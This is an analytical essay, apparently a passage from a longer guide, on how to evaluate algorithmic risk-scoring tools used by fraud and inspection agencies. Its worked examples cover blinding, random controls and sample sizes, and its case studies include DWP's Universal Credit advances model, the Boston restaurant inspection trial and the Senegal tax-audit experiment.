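Estimates of extra tax revenue raise a similar difficulty. Battaglini and colleagues used records of past tax audits in Italy to estimate how much more evasion the authority would detect if an algorithm chose some of the taxpayers to audit. A tax authority cares about detected evasion because it can't collect the rest. But an increase in detected evasion does not prove that the algorithm finds the taxpayers who evade most. Suppose 20% of one type of return involves evasion, and auditors detect 90% of those cases. For another type, 30% involves evasion,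 and auditors detect 40% of those cases. Moving 100 audits from the second type to the first would raise the number of findings from 12 to 18, even though evasion is less common in the first type.

### Using officers' agreement as evidence

If officers never inspect some kinds of case, the evaluator could assume that they are right not to, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest in their 2018 paper. Their method first trains a model to predict whether an expert will investigate a case, which is easier than predicting the outcome because the decision is on record for every case. If the predicted chance of investigation is very low (below 5% in their experiments), they assume that the experts are right and label the case as negative. They then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

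This assumption could make the bounds for the flagged cases in the earlier example much tighter. Suppose 200 of the 400 uninspected cases are of a type that officers almost never inspect. If we assume that inspecting them would have produced no findings, only the other 200 results are unknown, and the hit rate for all flagged cases is between 12% and 32% instead of between 12% and 52%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, using 83,311 reports about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014. They trained models to predict whether a child would enter care within two years. Adding the cases that workers confidently dismissed made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few of them. A model trained only on investigated cases already gave most of the children in the dismissed cases fairly low scores.

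The researchers also created a partly artificial version of the data in which workers were always right to dismiss a case. The model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the cases workers had confidently dismissed, but this failure appeared only when the researchers included dismissed cases in the test. A standard test on investigated cases alone can therefore miss a serious problem. Because the researchers built the workers' accuracy into the data, the result is not evidence that real workers are right about the cases they dismiss.

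Most agencies have only one officer's decision for each case, so they can't see directly whether officers agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate agreement from such records. The researchers train a model to predict experts' decisions, then measure how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. If the model is confident and many experts influence the prediction, they infer that the experts agree. If only one or two do, the apparent agreement may just reflect those experts' habits.

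Officers can agree and still be wrong. The 2021 paper acknowledges that experts may share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that observed data alone cannot rule this out. It suggests checking whether the decisions that experts agree on fall unevenly on different demographic groups. A large difference would be a reason for caution, but the researchers do not consider the check conclusive, and the groups may really differ in risk.

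In inspection, officers may also agree for reasons unrelated to risk. They might all skip remote farms because the drive takes half a day, or small traders because their manager wants large recoveries. The 2018 method assumes that an expert's decision reflects a prediction about the case, so the evaluator should first find out whether officers skip these cases because they expect them to be compliant. Even if they do, that belief is untested if officers never inspect such cases. A small random sample would be a better check than any analysis of past decisions. If officers inspected 60 of these cases at random and found nothing, the hit rate for the whole type would probably be below 5%.

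## Random control cases and officers who do not see the score

If officers check a random sample of cases, the evaluator no longer has to guess what they would have found in the cases they skipped. If they also don't know which cases the tool picked, they have no reason to treat those cases differently.

Blinding means hiding a case's score and the reason the agency selected it from the officer. An evaluation that combines blinding with randomly drawn control cases can remove most of the distortions that come from past records.

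### The procedure in order

1. Draw control cases at random from all the cases the tool has scored. If there are too many flagged cases to check, draw those at random too. Officers then have no say in which cases get a result, which removes the selective labels problem.
2. Mix flagged and control cases in one queue, in the same proportions every week. Otherwise the controls may arrive in a quiet month, when officers have more time, or in a season with fewer offences.
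3. Remove the score and the reason for selection from the file. Officers then can't defer to the flag, search flagged cases for longer or judge them more strictly because of it.
4. Assign the cases to officers at random. Skilled officers and strict officers will each get a similar mix of flagged and control cases, so differences between officers no longer distort the lift.
5. Fix the checking protocol before the first case goes out, including which documents to request, how long to spend and the smallest error to record. This removes differences in effort and in what counts as a finding.
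6. Have other officers re-check a random sample from both groups without knowing the first result. The earlier steps should make the detection rate and the false-finding rate similar in the two groups, but only a second check can measure them.
7. Compare the hit rates, and account for every case in the original draw. If officers drop the cases they couldn't finish, such as claimants who never replied, their choices affect the result again.

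An agency needs both blinding and random assignment. The true lift in the running example is 3. With random assignment alone, the measured lift would be 4.8 if officers search flagged cases harder. With blinding alone, it would be 6 if the more skilled officer gets all the flagged cases.

Some controls will happen to have high scores, and they have to stay in the control group. Suppose the tool flags 10% of cases, and 30% of flagged cases and 10% of all cases involve offences. The offence rate among unflagged cases is then 7.8%. An evaluator who removed the high-scoring cases from the controls would get a lift of 3.9 instead of 3. This is a valid comparison of flagged with unflagged cases, but it overstates how much better the tool is than random selection.

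### When officers can guess

Officers can sometimes work out which cases the tool flagged even when they do not see the score. For example, a tool might flag claims that share a bank account with another claim, and an officer who opens the file will see the shared account. Officers who have worked with a tool for years may also recognise the patterns it often flags.

Suppose officers guess correctly 70% of the time whether a case was flagged or a control. They detect 80% of offences in cases they believe the tool flagged and 50% in the others. They then detect 71% of offences in flagged cases and 59% in controls, which gives hit rates of 21.3% and 5.9% and a lift of 3.6. Imperfect blinding has removed about two-thirds of the error that would occur if officers always knew which cases were flagged.

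An evaluator can test the blinding by asking officers to guess which cases the tool flagged and which are random controls. If half the cases are controls, officers who can't tell the difference will be right about 50% of the time, and 200 guesses will measure this to within about 7 percentage points. Officers who guess after the check will tend to say that a case with a finding was flagged, so a good tool will make the blinding look worse than it was. Asking before the check avoids this but prompts officers to think about the flag. One solution is to show the opening file to officers who won't check the case and ask them to guess instead.

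Time records are another way to test whether officers can tell flagged cases from controls. If officers average 50 minutes on flagged cases without a finding and 35 minutes on controls without one, they probably know or suspect which is which.

It is harder to decide what to do when officers search a case for longer because the file looks suspicious. Good officers do this with or without a tool, and an agency would not want them to stop. But the longer searches raise detection among flagged cases, because the files the tool flags will often look suspicious to the officer too. A fixed protocol limits this effect by requiring the same search in every case, but the evaluation then measures officers' work under the protocol, which may be more thorough or more mechanical than their usual work.

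### How many cases to check

The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₀(1 − h₀)] / (h₁ − h₀)²

where h₁ is the expected hit rate among flagged cases and h₀ the expected rate among controls. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

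In the running example, officers detect 60% of offences, so the hit rates are 18% and 6%. The term in square brackets is 0.1476 + 0.0564 = 0.204 and the squared difference is 0.0144, so the formula gives about 111 cases in each group. For hit rates of 3% and 2%, it gives about 3,800 in each group, because the squared difference is 144 times smaller.

An evaluation needs more cases when officers miss offences. If officers caught every offence, the hit rates would be 30% and 10%, and 59 cases in each group would be enough. Missing 40% of offences almost doubles the number of cases needed.

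These sample sizes are only large enough to show that the tool does better than chance. With 111 cases in each group, an evaluator would expect about 20 findings among flagged cases and 7 among controls. The 95% confidence interval around a lift of 3 would run from about 1.3 to 6.9, so the tool could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. With 1,500 cases in each group, the interval would narrow to between 2.4 and 3.8.

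More than three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty comes from the controls, because they produce few findings. Agencies usually have plenty of results for flagged cases, and adding more hardly helps. Raising the number of flagged cases from 1,500 to 10,000 would narrow the interval only to between 2.4 and 3.7.

### False findings and the second check

Blinding and random assignment make false findings equally common among compliant cases in both groups but don't eliminate them. Suppose officers record an offence in 2% of compliant cases. The hit rate becomes 18% + 70% × 2% = 19.4% among flagged cases and 6% + 90% × 2% = 7.8% among controls, so the measured lift drops from 3 to about 2.5.

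The same 2% false-positive rate distorts the lift more when offences are rare. If 3% of flagged cases and 1% of controls involve offences, and officers catch all of them, the recorded hit rates are 4.9% and 3.0%. The measured lift is then 1.7 instead of the true 3.

If the false-finding rate f is the same in both groups, the evaluator can correct the lift without knowing the detection rate:

true lift = (h₁ − f) / (h₀ − f)

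In the running example, this is (19.4 − 2) / (7.8 − 2) = 17.4 / 5.8, or 3. The detection rate multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction, so it cancels.

This reduces the work in the second check. To correct the lift, senior officers only need to re-check the recorded findings and strike out the false ones. With 1,000 cases in each group, they would re-check 194 findings among flagged cases, about 14 of them false, and 78 among controls, about 18 of them false. To learn how common offences are, the agency also needs to re-check some of the cases without a finding, which takes much more work because the second officer has to search for an offence that may not be there.

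The senior officers should not know which findings came from flagged cases either. Otherwise they may accept doubtful findings from flagged cases and strike out more of the findings from other cases.

### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP's tool for scoring requests for Universal Credit advances is one of the few risk tools in government with a published evaluation that uses both random controls and blinding. DWP has used the tool since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). When the tool refers a request, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker decides.

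The statistical annex to DWP's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025 explains how the department builds its control sample. The annex and DWP's public record of the tool together describe only some of the seven steps.

| Step | What DWP has published |
|---|---|
| Random controls | DWP combines a random sample of low-risk requests with a random sample of high-risk ones |
| Mixing | Caseworkers receive a blend of high-risk and control referrals |
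| Blinding | Caseworkers get no risk rating and do not learn that the model made the referral |
| Random assignment to caseworkers | No description |
| Fixed protocol | Caseworkers review "all available and relevant information" |
| Second check | No description |
| Comparison | A ratio of 2.9, without the hit rates or the number of controls |

Caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in the model's high-risk requests as in the random sample. DWP's claim that the model is around three times as effective as random selection comes from this ratio.

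DWP reports that the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If half the sample came from each group and DWP simply counted the frauds, the hit rate for high-risk requests could be at most twice the rate for the whole sample, even if caseworkers found no fraud in the low-risk half. The reported ratio is higher than that, so DWP must have weighted the results, or else "equal proportions" means that it drew the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests. Either method would give a proper estimate for all requests.

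The missing numbers matter more because fraud in advances is probably uncommon, so the control sample may have contained few confirmed cases. If caseworkers confirmed fraud in 20 controls, the 95% confidence interval around 2.9 would run from about 1.9 to 4.5, even with unlimited data on high-risk requests. With 100 confirmed cases, it would run from about 2.4 to 3.5. DWP could publish these counts without revealing how the model works, although it has withheld the scale of the model's use because it says disclosure could hamper crime prevention.

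DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the payment, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model. Claimants can appeal, but appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. If caseworkers wrongly refuse the same share of honest requests in both groups, the model's true lift is higher than 2.9. If they can tell which requests the model picked and are stricter with those, the true lift may be lower.

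Caseworkers presumably realise that something triggered each referral, since DWP approves many other requests automatically. This may raise the refusal rate in both groups, but it should do little harm to the comparison because the controls arrive as referrals too.

### What the model saves

The National Audit Office puts the model's savings at £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from DWP's then permanent secretary, gives a similar figure of less than £5.0 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected. Dividing the £4.4 million by these rejections gives about £630 each, close to the average advance of about £570.

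If the lift was 2.9 throughout, the same number of random checks would have led to about 2,400 rejections. The model's ranking would then account for the other 4,600, or about £2.9 million of the £4.4 million saved. DWP can't say whether this covers the cost of the model, because it does not separate that cost from its wider spending on data analytics.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who thinks the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The rejections come to around 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024/25. DWP replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, that people always make the final decision and that safeguards protect genuine claimants. Both sides can be right, since a tool can rank cases well and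 still save little if little fraud is left to find.

Schofield also argues that DWP's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraud. He cites a 2020 estimate of £100 million to £150 million in fraudulent advances over 18 months, or £67 million to £100 million a year. DWP's later estimates, which use a wider definition of fraud, were £20 million to £85 million for 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024/25. Fraud seems to have fallen since 2020, but the last two ranges overlap too much to show a fall after the model went into regular use in May 2022. The control sample can't show how many fraudsters DWP's controls have deterred either, because it measures only how well the model picks requests.

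### Disparities between groups of claimants

DWP's assessment also compares how often the model refers different groups and how often those referrals are correct. A figure of 2 in the table below means the outcome is twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
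| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks because it is for people aged 66 and over, who can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct.

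DWP considers it a good outcome if both figures for a group are above 1 or both are below 1. This test seems poorly chosen. Couples pass it because the model referred them slightly less often than single claimants and their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. That large a gap in correctness suggests that the model still refers too many couples. Non-UK nationals fail the test, although their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals.

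That does not show that the model treats nationalities fairly, because honest non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to have to supply extra evidence. Caseworkers could also see the information in each claim, and if they refused honest non-UK nationals more readily, the referrals would look more accurate than they were. Hiding the score from officers does not remove prejudices they already have. To check for these, DWP could have a second caseworker review the same evidence with the claimant's nationality removed, at least where nationality is not relevant to the decision.

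DWP argues that consistent figures suggest the model refers each group in line with how common fraud is in that group, but its second measure covers only the requests that the model referred. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, and the model refers 500 from each, of which 50 are fraudulent. Both figures would be 1, even if the remaining requests included 50 frauds in one group and 500 in the other. Only the random sample of low-risk requests could reveal this difference, and DWP has not published the sample's results by group. The sample may be too small to break down by group, which is another reason to want to know its size.

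Campaigners have mostly criticised the secrecy around the model and the gaps in the testing. DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of claimants, and age was the only legally protected characteristic that met this threshold in 2024/25. Trendall reports Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier analysis, from February 2024, that covered disability and marital status and found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it tested. Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP's annual report for that year mentioned no immediate concerns and gave no results.

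Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* estimates that the model scores about a million people a year, and calls on DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. DWP says disparities do not imply that any group is more likely to commit fraud, because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances and their requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group.

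The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reached a more favourable conclusion. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports that it saw classified information from DWP that assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It closed the case without further action. Outsiders can't check that evidence, and a model that leaves out nationality can still produce a disparity if other characteristics of the claim are correlated with nationality.

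DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities, so these figures and the lift may have changed by the time of its July 2026 letter on the model's effectiveness.

### Random checks under a different protocol

Another DWP programme shows what can happen if flagged and random cases go through different checks. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent checks whether the payments on an existing Universal Credit claim are correct. DWP picks most of the claims using simple rules based on signs of a higher risk of error.

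The National Audit Office reports that agents found something incorrect in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024/25. In the same year, DWP found something incorrect in 24% of a random sample of Universal Credit claims it examined for its annual fraud and error statistics. On these figures, the lift is 0.83, so the targeting seems to be worse than choosing claims at random.

DWP replied that the two exercises have different aims and methods. The annual statistics count any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. A 40p mistake would therefore count in the random sample but might not in a targeted review.

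The reviews also include some claims that DWP picks at random, which would make a better control group if agents check them in the same way. The National Audit Office mentions a DWP analysis from October 2024 in which targeting raised the share of claims found to have errors by around 12 percentage points. If that gap applied to the 2024/25 hit rate of 20%, random claims checked in the same way would have a hit rate of about 8%, and the lift would be about 2.5. This is a rough calculation, since the 20% includes some random reviews and the analysis covers an earlier period. Still, whether the targeting looks useless or fairly good seems to depend on the choice of control group.

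The programme also shows why random assignment matters. Since September 2024, DWP has used both its own agents and a contractor's, who must hand over any claim that needs a decision on benefit entitlement. DWP trains them to keep reviews consistent, but if the contractor received a different mix of claims, any remaining difference in how its agents search would affect the comparison.

*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK) reports that DWP is testing a machine-learning model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. Critics in the article point out that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Judging the selection from that figure also requires the error rate among randomly chosen claims reviewed under the same protocol. If that rate is 8%, then 21% is a respectable result, but if it is 20%, the selection adds almost nothing.

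### Standing programmes of random checks

An agency that already checks random cases to measure fraud can use them to test a risk tool. DWP samples claims for five or six benefits each year, and the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that this sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025/26. For other benefits, DWP uses the last measured rate or, if it has never sampled the benefit, usually the rate of a similar one. DWP has no formal programme of this kind for advances.

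The IRS has run random audits for decades. The National Research Program, which succeeded the programme that supplied Feinstein's data, began with returns for 2001. The IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to build the formulas that score ordinary returns.

Comparing hit rates between random and ordinary audits would repeat the problem with DWP's reviews, because the audits differ in thoroughness. Feinstein's random audits found understated income in about two-thirds of returns. That rate would be hard for many targeted programmes to match if they examined only a few issues on each return.

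A better method is to apply the tool to the random audits after the fact. The evaluator scores every return in the programme, using only what the agency knew before the audit, and compares the audit results for high and low scores. Suppose the IRS has 3,000 random audits, with findings in 180 (6%). The tool would have flagged 300 of these returns, and 54 of them (18%) had findings, which is a lift of 3. The score can't have influenced the examiners, since the tool did not exist when they did the audits.

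If the random audits have already taken place, the agency can use them to test any number of tools at almost no extra cost. The returns used for the test have to be different from those used to build the tool, or the result will be too favourable. A purely random sample is poor for testing tools that flag very few cases. If a tool flags one return in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three flagged returns. The agency can include more flagged returns by taking extra cases from high-risk groups, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

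Random audits also share a limit with every other design in which ordinary officers do the checking, because they miss well-hidden evasion.

### What random checks cost honest people

Most people in a control group have done nothing wrong. In the running example, 1,500 controls would include 1,350 honest people. An evaluation that needs 3,800 controls to tell a hit rate of 3% from one of 2% would check more than 3,700 honest people, even if every finding is real.

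The burden on claimants depends on the check. For advances, DWP reports a median delay of one day for high-risk requests that a caseworker approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control picked out. A day may matter to someone who has asked for money to pay bills, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. In a Targeted Case Review, claimants have two weeks to provide evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands put him under serious "psychological strain".

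A badly designed check can do much more harm. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to look for people who had left the country but still claimed Child Benefit. It suspended the payments of more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC had dropped the check of payroll records it used in the pilot. It later restored that check and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. This exercise was targeted, but a random one with the same procedure would have put even more eligible claimants at risk, because fewer of those selected would have left the country.

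Some people object that an agency should not investigate anyone without grounds for suspicion. In 1995, the IRS dropped a planned round of random audits after budget cuts and complaints about the burden on taxpayers. The objection is strongest for intrusive checks, such as a home search or a long audit that requires an accountant.

For lighter checks, random and targeted selection differ less than it seems. In the running example, 700 out of 1,000 people the tool flags are honest, compared with 900 out of 1,000 controls. Replacing 1,000 flagged checks with random ones therefore means checking 200 more honest people. The agency also makes 120 fewer findings, because the hit rate falls from 18% to 6%.

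Without random checks, agencies usually keep using a tool without knowing whether it works. A tool that flags 50,000 people a year and does no better than chance would put tens of thousands of honest people through checks every year, and a control group of 1,500 could show that it doesn't work. Random checks can also reveal that a tool misses offences in some groups while it burdens others. People in a group that a tool refers too often probably have the most to gain from random checks. Checking a small random share of requests is also mild compared with what DWP did before it had the model and its other data-driven controls, when it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance.

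An agency can reduce the burden of random checks by calculating the sample size in advance and checking no more cases than that. It can consult its own records before asking people for documents, and it can keep paying them during the check if it can recover the money later. It has to treat the flagged cases in the evaluation the same way. If it pauses payment only for flagged claimants, they will have a stronger reason to reply, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

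The agency also has to decide what to tell the people it checks. Honest claimants may reasonably want to know that they were chosen at random and that nobody suspects them. But if the agency tells them this before the check, some will mention it to the officer and undo the blinding. The agency can instead send both groups the same letter, explaining that it checks some cases at random and others because of risk, and that it will tell each person which applied once the check is over.

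## Trials that compare the tool's selections with officers' own

Random control cases show whether a tool does better than chance. Without a tool, however, officers at most agencies would choose cases from experience, not at random. An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool therefore needs to know whether the tool picks better cases than its officers do.

In trials, researchers gave restaurant inspectors in Boston and tax inspectors in Senegal a mix of cases the inspectors had chosen and cases an algorithm had chosen. In both places, inspectors left many of the algorithm's cases unchecked, and the results depend heavily on how one counts those cases.

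### The Boston restaurant trial

Boston has 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors, who each cover a part of the city for two years. They are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but don't have time, so they decide which ones to visit first. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared the inspectors' choices with those of two algorithms over eight weeks in February and March 2016.

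1. At the start of each two-week period, the head inspector asked inspectors to rank the restaurants in their area in the order they thought they should inspect them.
2. A "data-poor" algorithm ranked the restaurants in each area by their average number of violations at past inspections. A "data-rich" algorithm used a machine-learning model that also drew on information from Yelp, a customer review site, such as ratings, prices and opening hours.
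3. The city took the top restaurants from all three rankings and shuffled them into one list for each inspector.
4. Inspectors worked from the list and recorded violations as usual. A minor violation, such as a building defect, counted for one point, a critical one for two, and one that could cause food-borne illness for five.

Glaeser and colleagues then compared each method's 20 top-ranked restaurants. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

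| | Inspectors' ranking | Data-poor algorithm | Data-rich algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per inspected restaurant | 8.19 | 12.21 | 12.70 |
| Share of listed restaurants inspected | 61.0% | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Points per listed restaurant | 5.00 | 3.95 | 3.96 |

Inspectors found about 50% more violation points per visit at restaurants the algorithms had picked than at restaurants from their own ranking. But they visited only about half as large a share of the algorithms' picks, so their own ranking produced about a quarter more points per restaurant listed.

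The trial does not show whether the Yelp data helped. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft that does not name the city, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues estimate the difference between the two algorithms at 0.15 points, with a confidence interval from about −3.8 to 4.1.

### Two ways to count the missing inspections

The first row of the table covers only completed inspections, so it leaves out every restaurant that nobody visited. The last row covers all the restaurants on each assigned list and gives the unvisited ones zero points. Medical researchers make a similar choice when some patients don't take the drug a trial assigned them.

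Skipped inspections affect the two measures differently. The average for completed inspections has the selective labels problem. If inspectors visited only the dirtiest restaurants on an algorithm's list, this average will make the algorithm's ranking look better than it was. The average per listed restaurant doesn't have this problem, because it measures what the list produced in the trial. But it counts an uninspected restaurant as having no violations, so even an algorithm with a good ranking will score badly if inspectors ignore its list.

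The average per listed restaurant is also a poor guide to what would happen if the city switched to an algorithm, because inspectors had to divide their time among the three methods' choices. They visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, or about 20 each, so visiting one of their own choices often meant visiting one fewer of an algorithm's. If the lists had contained only an algorithm's choices, each inspector would presumably still have done about 20 inspections. At the averages in the table, 20 visits to inspectors' own choices would produce 164 points, compared with 254 for 20 visits to the data-rich algorithm's choices.

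Even the inspectors' lead per listed restaurant disappears if the calculation includes the empty places in the top 20s. Some inspectors ranked fewer than 20 restaurants, so only 72% of the places in the inspectors' top 20s are filled in the data, compared with 93% and 94% for the algorithms. With the empty places included, the yields are 3.6 points per place for the inspectors and 3.7 for each algorithm.

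The same restaurant could also count for more than one method. In the later draft, Glaeser and colleagues separated out the restaurants that only one method had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 58% of those that only they had chosen and found 6.8 points on average. They visited 29% of the data-poor algorithm's exclusive choices and 27% of the data-rich algorithm's, and found almost 12 points on average in each group. The yields per listed restaurant are 4.0, 3.4 and 3.2 points respectively, so the inspectors' choices still did better per listed restaurant but worse per visit.

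### Whether inspectors visited the algorithms' best suggestions

The algorithms' 50% advantage could come from how inspectors chose among the suggestions. Suppose the restaurants that inspectors skipped on their own lists were as dirty as the ones they visited, averaging 8.19 points. The data-rich algorithm's advantage would then disappear if the 69% of its suggestions that inspectors skipped averaged only 6.1 points, about half the average for those they visited.

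Inspectors would have had to be very good at spotting the worst kitchens on the algorithm's list. That seems unlikely, since the restaurants they ranked highly themselves were cleaner on average than the algorithms' choices. They might still have known things that weren't in the algorithms' data, for example that a restaurant with a bad history had a new owner.

Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had concentrated on the top of the algorithms' rankings. In the 2019 analysis, the restaurants inspectors visited from the data-poor list ranked 1.5 places higher on average than those they visited from their own list. There was no significant difference for the data-rich list, and in the later draft the small differences were in the opposite direction. The researchers also found that a restaurant's rank did not predict its violations, so visiting the top of the list should not have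 mattered much.

This last result is weaker than it sounds. For the data-rich list, the margin of error is about 0.24 points per place, or about 4.5 points between first place and twentieth, which is about as large as the algorithm's whole advantage. A check based on rank also can't detect choices that inspectors made for reasons outside the data. The later draft acknowledges that the unvisited restaurants may have been much cleaner.

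A modest number of extra inspections would have settled the matter. The standard errors in the later draft imply that violation points had a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 8 within each group. If the city had inspected a random 50 of the unvisited restaurants the data-rich algorithm had selected, their average violation score would have had a margin of error of about two points, small enough to distinguish an average of 6 from one of 12.

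### What the inspectors knew

The city did not tell inspectors that an algorithm had chosen some of the restaurants. It presented the list as a "new way of doing inspections" and said that the data team had added restaurants that seemed more likely to have violations.

Shuffling the list did not blind the inspectors, because they had submitted their own rankings shortly before. Anyone who remembered their ranking could tell which restaurants the data team had added, and knew that these were supposed to be worse. If inspectors detected half of the violations at their own choices and three-quarters at the additions, they would have found 50% more per restaurant at the additions even if all the restaurants had the same number of violations. Inspectors might instead have rushed through visits they had not wanted to make, and so missed more violations at the additions.

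An agency could avoid this by having officers swap areas for the trial. Each officer would then check a mixture of a colleague's choices and the tool's, and would have no ranking of their own to compare with the list. Officers would lack local knowledge of how to search, but this would affect both kinds of case.

Differences in strictness between inspectors are less of a concern. All three methods ranked restaurants within each inspector's area, so strict and lenient inspectors had a similar mix of the methods' selections on their lists. The main analysis did not compare results inspector by inspector, but nearly all inspectors favoured their own choices, so it is less likely that strict inspectors did most of the inspections the algorithms selected.

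### Why inspectors skipped the algorithms' choices

Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the city had not mentioned an algorithm and inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data. When city staff asked them afterwards, the most common reason they gave was that the recommendations ignored distance.

The later draft casts doubt on this. The restaurant an inspector visited next was often farther away than an unvisited one from an algorithm's ranking. Inspectors didn't do much better on other goals either. The restaurants they chose had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' choices, and neither difference was statistically significant. The published article, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider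 other objectives, but without improving outcomes.

Glaeser and colleagues think inspectors relied on their own rules of thumb about which restaurants have violations, such as older businesses and chains, but the evidence is only suggestive.

The inspectors' ranking may have reflected more than their predictions of violations. According to the later draft, the head inspector asked them for the order in which they intended to visit restaurants. Some may have put a restaurant near the top because it was overdue or on their way. The trial is still a fair comparison of the algorithms with the city's usual practice, but it may understate how well inspectors can predict violations when they try.

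About 54% of the restaurants the algorithms ranked highly served ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors' choices. Violation points don't measure this side effect, and Glaeser and colleagues warn that managers would have to decide explicitly what limits to set on it. The city used data to target inspections for a few more years, then went back to its old system.

Inspectors outside Boston also ignored recommendations. All 29 inspection departments that the researchers interviewed for the draft left the final choice to inspectors. In one department with its own algorithm, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations.

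### The Senegal tax-audit experiment

In Senegal, a tool did worse than officers on both measures. Until 2018, the country's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. According to *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), such discretion lets inspectors use "soft" information that is not in any database, but it also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

In *How to target enforcement at scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe how they and the tax administration changed the way firms were selected for audit. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, inspectors and the algorithm chose equal shares and the researchers picked the rest at random. The paper gives the random share as 10% in one place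 and 20% in another. The 2019 programme alone covered 1,298 firms.

The algorithm combined two kinds of warning sign, discrepancies and anomalies. Discrepancies were conflicts between a firm's tax return and other records, such as declared sales lower than its customs records implied. Anomalies were figures that were unusual compared with those of similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. The researchers set the weights by judgement, giving more to discrepancies. They preferred this to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and because there were few digital records of past audits to train a model on.

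Inspectors knew which firms they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets labelled both the algorithm's choices and the random ones "New methods". The researchers proposed an order that alternated between the two sources, and the head of the tax administration told staff to follow it, but nobody could enforce it.

The experiment could not randomise which firms each method chose, because its purpose was to compare those choices. If both methods chose the same firm, the researchers replaced it on the algorithm's list with the next-highest-scoring firm. This removed some of the algorithm's best choices, but it can't have mattered much because very few firms were on both lists.

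*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports in its current abstract that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by officers, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

### How the Senegal result changed

Earlier versions of the study reported something quite different.

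| Version | Chance that an algorithm-selected audit went ahead | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 papers | 4 points lower (2022) | Equivalent rates |
| 2024 abstract | Lower | Similar amount |
| 2025 paper, first figures | 18 points lower | 89% less |
| 2025 paper, current figures | 17 points lower | 47% less |

*How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) and its 2022 successor found that the tool's selections and the inspectors' had equivalent evasion rates, meaning detected evasion as a share of the firm's turnover. The 2022 abstract adds that inspectors' selections uncovered more evasion in absolute terms because the firms were larger, but the paper's results show no statistically significant difference in the absolute amounts either.

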